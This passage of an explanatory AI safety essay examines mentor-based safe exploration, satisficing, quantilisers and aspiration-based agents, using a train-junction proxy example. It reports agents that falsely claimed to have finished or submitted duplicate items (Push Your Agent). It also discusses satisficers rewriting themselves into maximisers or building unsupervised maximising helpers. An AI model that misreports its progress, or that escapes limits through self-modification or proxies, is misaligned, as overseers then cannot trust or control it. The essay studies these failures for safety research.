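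The 2025 paper instead compares the logarithms of the agent's and the mentor's chances of avoiding catastrophe. A regret of 0.01 then means that the agent's chance is about 99 per cent of the mentor's. An agent that is certain to crash no longer passes, although one that copies a bad mentor still does.

The same paper extends the result to agents that seek reward as well as safety in a world where some changes are permanent. If one unexplored action leads to "Heaven" for ever and another to "Hell", an agent without help cannot know which to try. Many earlier guarantees avoid this problem by comparing the agent with a better policy only in the states the agent reaches. An agent in Hell then has no regret, since nothing it could do there would help. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state and follows their own path, so the agent's regret includes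 everything it lost by going to Hell. They prove that this regret, too, becomes negligible per step as T grows.

### Golden handcuffs

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) set a threshold on the value the agent predicts, rather than on true value. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent initially believes they could fall as low as −L. After a long run of good rewards, it sees little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. A mentor takes over whenever the predicted value of the agent's best plan is −1 or lower.

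If L = 999 and an agent otherwise expects a reward of 1 for ever, it hands over control once its best plan has a 0.2 per cent chance of leading to a reward of −999 for ever. A larger L makes the agent more cautious but weakens the performance guarantee, in which most terms grow at least as fast as L².

Mentors also take over at random times so that the agent can learn from them. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent then does about as well as its best mentor at all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps. The random takeovers become rarer only slowly. If the agent discounts later rewards by 1 per cent per step, then under the theorem's schedule mentors are in control about 70 per cent of the time around the millionth step, and about 26 per cent around the billionth.

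The safety guarantee covers events that a short computer program can recognise. The agent's own optimisation never causes such an event before a mentor has. Mentors need only know a safe action, not recognise every dangerous one. But the guarantee no longer covers an event once any mentor has caused it, so it depends on the most reckless mentor. Adding a mentor can improve performance, because the agent learns to match the best one, but it also adds someone who might cause the event first.

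A program can easily recognise "both trains turn", so the agent would never be the first to crash the trains at the junction. But if the dispatchers were its mentors, one of them would eventually set bb. The agent would then see that the crash scores 1.0, the proxy's maximum, and the guarantee would not stop it from setting bb again.

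## Is it safer to accept a good enough result?

A maximiser at the junction sets bb because it scores 1.0 instead of 0.9. An agent that accepted 0.9 would have no reason to prefer the crash, which is one argument for asking an AI system for a good enough score instead of the best one.

The idea of accepting a good enough result comes from the economist Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). In one example, a homeowner decides that $15,000 is an acceptable price and takes the first offer that reaches it. Working out the best price to hold out for would require almost complete information about future offers, which sellers do not have. In another, a chess player looks for a good move rather than the best one. Simon estimated that eight moves by each player allow about 10²⁴ variations, and found that searching for clearly good positions reduced the lines he had to examine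 to fewer than 100. In a 1956 paper, he used the word "satisfice" for this way of choosing.

Simon wanted to describe how people cope with limited knowledge and computing power, not to propose a safety measure. His house seller wants money and can read the amount on the offer, so he sets his level on the thing he wants. The designer of an AI system has to set the level on a proxy. The catastrophe threshold τ is a level of expected true utility, which nobody can measure directly. An agent can check that it has reached its satisficing level, but this shows that it is above τ only if the proxy is accurate for the option it chose.

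Researchers use "satisficer" for at least three kinds of agent:

- one that accepts any option whose proxy score reaches a level;
- one that accepts any policy whose expected proxy score reaches a level;
- one that aims for a particular score, or a range of scores, and treats overshooting as a failure too.

### A level for each option

Suppose the junction agent accepts any setting with a proxy score of at least 0.9. Both aa and the crash qualify, so the result depends on how the agent chooses between them. If it takes the acceptable setting with the highest score, it crashes the trains every time and true utility is 0. If it chooses each with equal probability, expected true utility is 0.45. If it chooses them in the same proportions as the dispatchers would, it sets aa 600 times for every crash, which gives an expected true utility of about 0.899 and a crash rate of 0.17 per cent.

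| Required proxy score | Acceptable settings | True utility, choosing evenly | True utility, choosing as the dispatchers would | Crash rate, choosing as the dispatchers would |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | All four | 0.500 | 0.775 | 0.10% |
| 0.7 | aa, ab, bb | 0.533 | 0.840 | 0.12% |
| 0.9 | aa, bb | 0.450 | 0.899 | 0.17% |
| 0.95 | bb | 0 | 0 | 100% |

An agent that chooses among the options scoring at least 0.9 as the dispatchers would is a quantiliser. The dispatchers reach that score in 60.1% of their decisions, so q = 0.601, and any expected cost is at most 1/0.601 (about 1.7) times its level under the dispatchers. This safety comes from the base distribution, which here is the dispatchers' habits. If the agent kept the 0.9 threshold but started from habits that used all four settings equally, it would crash the trains half the time.

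Simon's seller gets this protection automatically, because his offers come from ordinary buyers and he takes the first acceptable one. Suppose an agent drew settings one at a time, each as often as the dispatchers would think of it, and took the first to reach a score of 0.9. It would also crash in 0.17 per cent of decisions, and would need fewer than two tries on average. An agent that searched in a different order could first come across a setting that causes a crash.

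In the last row of the table, the level is so high that only the crash, which scores 0.95, reaches it, so the agent has to crash the trains. A designer can guard against this without knowing true utility by checking how often people's own decisions reach the level. If about 600 of a thousand recorded decisions do, q is about 0.6. If hardly any do, q is close to zero and the limit on loss is weak.

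One part of Simon's theory would be risky in an AI system. He suggested that people raise their aspiration level when satisfactory options are easy to find and lower it when they are hard to find. An agent that searches fast would find most things easily. If it raised its level after each success at the junction, it would soon pass 0.9, and only crashing the trains scores higher than that. Giving up the search early makes a crash much less likely. If the agent looks for a score of 0.95, considers ten settings drawn from the dispatchers' habits, and goes back to 0.9 if none is good enough, it crashes the trains in about 1.2 per cent of decisions rather than all of them.

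### A level for the average

Setting the level on the expected score gives the agent more room to do harm. At the junction the proxy is wrong only about the crash, which it overrates by 1. For any policy, therefore,

expected true utility = expected proxy score − probability of a crash.

An agent can get an expected score of 0.9 by always setting aa. It can also get it by crashing the trains five times in six and setting ba otherwise, but the expected true utility of doing so is only 0.067. If the agent is allowed to score above 0.9, always crashing the trains also meets the requirement.

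Staying close to the dispatchers also helps here, but less than before. Among the policies with an expected score of at least 0.9, the Boltzmann optimiser at about k = 20.7 has the smallest KL divergence from the dispatchers. It crashes the trains in 1.3 per cent of decisions, nearly eight times as often as the agent that applies the same level to each setting. Because only the average score has to reach the level, the high scores from crashes can offset the low scores from late trains. Each use of ab, the shorter detour, scores 0.2 below the level and each crash scores 0.1 above it, so the policy causes about two crashes for every use of ab.

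Simon's own rule is stricter. The decision-maker looks for an action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory, so a small chance of an excellent result cannot compensate for a likely bad one. He also reports giving students and friends a problem in which one choice could lead to either a large profit or ruin, with odds they could not calculate. They were extremely reluctant to choose from the options given and tried to invent safer ones.

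A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) describes an agent that must bring the expected number of paperclips to at least 9. It would accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, since the expected number is 10, although it would almost certainly make none. The commenter suggests capping the value of each outcome at 9 before taking the average, which makes the gamble nearly worthless.

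At the junction, capping each score at 0.9 makes the crash tie with aa. Like the tied proxy discussed earlier, the capped proxy is not catastrophic by Cross and colleagues' definition, but some optimisers would still crash the trains. A cap also doesn't give the agent a reason to stop. Armstrong points out that a maximiser with a bounded utility function may obsessively count the paperclips it already has, because it can always become slightly more certain of the total.

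### A range with a ceiling

If an agent must score between 0.85 and 0.95 in each decision, its only acceptable setting at the junction is aa. The 0.95 ceiling rules out the crash, and true utility is 0.9, the best attainable. This result doesn't depend on the dispatchers' habits.

This works because the proxy overrates the crash so much that the crash scores higher than any real success. If the proxy gave the crash 0.9, the crash would be inside the range, and the agent might choose it. A ceiling protects only against errors large enough to lift a bad outcome above it. The designer also has to know roughly what a real success scores. A designer who expected a perfect score to be attainable might choose a range of 0.96 to 1.04, which would leave the crash as the only acceptable setting.

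If the range applies to the expected score instead, the ceiling adds little. Crashing five times in six still averages 0.9.

### Would a satisficer turn itself into a maximiser?

Armstrong's argument concerns agents that can rewrite themselves. He compares the expected utility U when there is an agent A that maximises U with the expected utility when A only satisfices:

E(U, given that A maximises U) ≥ E(U, given that A satisfices U).

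The inequality holds in general because a maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes makes a different one. Armstrong sets aside cases in which others punish an agent for being a maximiser. If a satisficer has found a complicated strategy that reaches its required level of expected utility, it could also reach that level by turning itself into a maximiser and leaving the strategy to its new self, which might be much simpler. Armstrong concludes that unless designers have programmed very good rules against this, we should assume that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers.

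The inequality shows that becoming a maximiser is acceptable to a satisficer, but it does not show that the satisficer would prefer it. Always setting aa also reaches 0.9, without any rewriting. Several commenters made this objection, and Armstrong replied that becoming a maximiser would meet the requirement by itself, whereas remaining a satisficer might not.

One commenter gave an example of a satisficer, Sally, who has a reason to become a maximiser. Sally needs an expected 9 paperclips and is about to toss a coin on a game show. If she loses, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she gets 10 if she refuses. Sally knows she would accept the 9 because it meets her level, so her expected total is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below the 9 she needs. A maximiser would refuse the offer and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9. Sally can therefore reach her level only by becoming a maximiser before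 the toss.

The example depends on Sally judging each choice as it comes. If she could commit to a whole strategy at the start, she could refuse the first prize. She would then act as a maximiser would in this game without becoming one. Another commenter observed that she could still use her ordinary way of choosing whenever several strategies met her level. The example also depends on her level being close to the best attainable. Sally has no need to change if her level is 8.5 or less, and no strategy is good enough if it is above 9.

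A range removes the incentive more directly. If Sally's aim were to keep the expected number of paperclips between 8 and 11, turning herself into an agent that wanted as many as possible would probably defeat it. Armstrong answered that an agent with such a range is already a maximiser with a bounded utility function, and he and the commenter agreed that the rest of their dispute was about words. The range still matters because it gives the agent a reason to avoid creating anything that would overshoot it. But a range for paperclips gives the agent no reason to limit anything else, such as how much electricity its helpers use.

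Even a satisficer that never alters itself could cause problems by building a maximising machine to collect resources. The satisficer could stop once it reached its target, while the machine carried on unsupervised. One commenter thought, however, that a satisficer might avoid trying to take over the world, since modest demands provoke less opposition.

Armstrong's conclusion seems too strong. It holds only if building a maximiser is easier than the other acceptable plans and the agent chooses the easiest one. If the agent instead samples acceptable plans in proportion to how often people would choose them, its chance of building a maximiser depends on how people behave. Suppose that people would build an unlimited maximiser once in a billion decisions, and that 60 per cent of their decisions reach the level. The agent would then build one at most about 1.7 times in a billion. But if people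 almost never reach the level by ordinary means, most of the acceptable plans could involve something like Armstrong's maximiser, and sampling would give little protection.

### Aspirations

SatisfIA, a volunteer project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, has developed agents that aim for a target throughout a long task. In the simplest version, the agent must make the expected total of some quantity equal a given number, called the aspiration. The project stresses "equal to" rather than "at least", because an agent told to reach at least some level could still maximise.

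The agent starts with a model of how the world responds to its actions. For each state, it works backwards from the end of the task to find the lowest and highest expected totals it could still achieve, and it does the same for each action. At each step it then does the following:

1. It gives every available action its own aspiration, within that action's range.
2. It picks two candidates, one with an aspiration at or below its current one and one with an aspiration at or above it.
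3. It chooses between them at random, with odds that make the average equal its current aspiration.
4. Once it sees the new state, it rescales the action's aspiration. If this lay a third of the way up the action's range, the new aspiration lies a third of the way up the new state's range.

In one of the project's examples, an agent goes shopping for apples. It can walk to the market, which always works, or take public transport, which gets it there in time with probability 2/3 and otherwise brings it home with nothing. At the market it can buy three apples or six. Suppose the aspiration is 3. The expected number of apples ranges from 3 to 6 if the agent walks and from 2 to 4 if it takes public transport.

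If the agent takes public transport, 3 is halfway up the range. At the market, where the range is again 3 to 6, it therefore aims for 4.5, which it meets by tossing a coin to choose between three apples and six. It comes home with 0, 3 or 6 apples, each with probability 1/3, so the expected number is 3. If it walks, it is certain to come home with 3.

SatisfIA proves that the expected total equals the aspiration if the aspiration lies within the starting state's range and the world model predicts correctly. The project admits that this guarantee is weak by itself, because it only covers an average. For example, an agent told to restore the pre-industrial average global temperature could meet that target by choosing at random, with the right odds, between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

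The aspiration can also be an interval, which leaves the agent more policies to choose from. If the top of the interval is the highest attainable total, the agent is a satisficer of the "at least" kind.

At the junction, an agent with an aspiration of 0.9 for the proxy has three candidates at or below the target (aa, ab and ba) and two at or above it (aa and bb). If it picks one from each group with equal chances, it crashes the trains in 25 per cent of decisions, and true utility is 0.65. If it picks them in the dispatchers' proportions, the crash rate is about 0.05 per cent, half the dispatchers' own rate. The expected proxy score is exactly 0.9 in both cases, so the guarantee holds.

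### Choosing among acceptable actions

A maximiser usually has only one best policy, or a few, whereas many policies meet an aspiration. Unlike ordinary satisficing, SatisfIA chooses among these policies by applying further criteria that do not depend on knowing human values in detail.

One criterion favours candidates whose aspirations are close to the current one, which tends to reduce the spread of results. At the junction it would select aa every time. Others are meant to discourage extreme actions, but the simple ones do not work well. The project tests them on an agent that has a week to collect 14 apples and can pick or eat at most six a day:

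- A penalty on aspirations near the ends of an action's range makes the agent pick the maximum of six on each of the first two days.
- A penalty on large daily harvests makes it pick nothing for four days, then two apples, then six on each of the last two days.
- The sum of the two penalties makes it pick six apples on the first day, then four, then two, then one.

None of these avoids extreme actions altogether, which the project attributes to their looking only one step ahead. It proposes criteria that look further, such as how much disorder the agent could cause from a given state if it tried, or how far the final state is likely to be from the initial one. It also warns against strictly minimising any combination of these criteria, because that would be one more misspecified objective. Instead, the agent should choose at random, using the criteria to make some candidates more likely than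 others.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once, with the same kind of guarantee for each. A railway could set one aspiration for punctuality and another for crashes. That would solve the problem at the junction, but only because crashes are easy to count and someone thought to count them.

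SatisfIA leaves two difficulties for later. Its agents might meet their aspirations by getting someone else to maximise, which is Armstrong's worry about helpers. The project also requires people to write the decision rule by hand rather than let it emerge from training, which rules out agents that consist of a single trained network, as most language models do.

### Tests on language models

Experiments with language models have tested looser forms of satisficing. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) introduces SITAlign, a method that maximises one reward, such as helpfulness, while keeping others, such as harmlessness, above set levels. At each step as the model generates text, SITAlign takes the ten most likely next tokens, estimates the rewards each would lead to, and adjusts their probabilities.

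To choose a level, the researchers generated 20 answers to each prompt in a safety dataset and scored them with a reward model for harmlessness on a scale from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged over 90 per cent of the answers scoring −12 or more to be harmless. With the level set at −12, SITAlign beat a method that maximises a weighted sum of rewards by 22.3 per cent on helpfulness, measured by how often GPT-4 rated a method's answers at least as good as the original model's. The weighted sum did better on harmlessness, as expected, because SITAlign does not try to exceed the level.

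The maximised reward can still be over-optimised, and the researchers leave to future work whether their method reduces this. The level is also imperfect, since up to a tenth of the answers scoring above −12 were harmful even before any selection for helpfulness. And because the method applies the level to an expected score, a policy could in principle comply by scoring 0 two-thirds of the time and −36 the rest.

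A satisficer also has to know when it has done enough. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Push Your Agent*, asked language-model agents to complete a given number of items, and counted only distinct items that an external program had verified. Agents often stopped early, submitted duplicates or claimed to have finished when they had not. Software that tracked verified progress eliminated duplicates in one type of task and raised success to between 69 and 78 per cent. In another type, similar software achieved 25 to 50 per cent success in settings where standard agents never succeeded. An agent that stops when its own count reaches the target is satisficing on a proxy that may be wrong.

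Other models go past the target. Pihlakas and Kuriakose gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini simple tasks in which they had to keep a quantity near a target of 100 (*BioBlue*, 2025). At each step, the model saw the history and decided how much to consume, while random changes pushed the quantity up or down. If the quantity was too high, the model could only wait. Each model did each task ten times, with 100 steps per run.

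Both models mostly succeeded with one quantity, but with two independent quantities, both sometimes drove one of them far beyond its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities near 100 for about 40 steps, then began to overconsume one, which finished 227 above its target. In another, it kept increasing its consumption of one quantity until the level was 10,984 above the target, while the other stayed within a few units of 100.

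Overshooting lowered the models' reward, so the fault was not in the objective. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have copied their own recent actions or fallen back on maximising. In the worst run, consumption mostly rose by five units at a time, from 75 to 80 to 85 and eventually to 325, which looks more like continuing a number pattern than maximising.

The published tables show selected failures without overall failure rates, and both models are small and date from 2024. The results therefore do not show how often current systems would fail in this way. A developer could also prevent this particular failure with a line of ordinary code that blocks consumption whenever the level is above 100.
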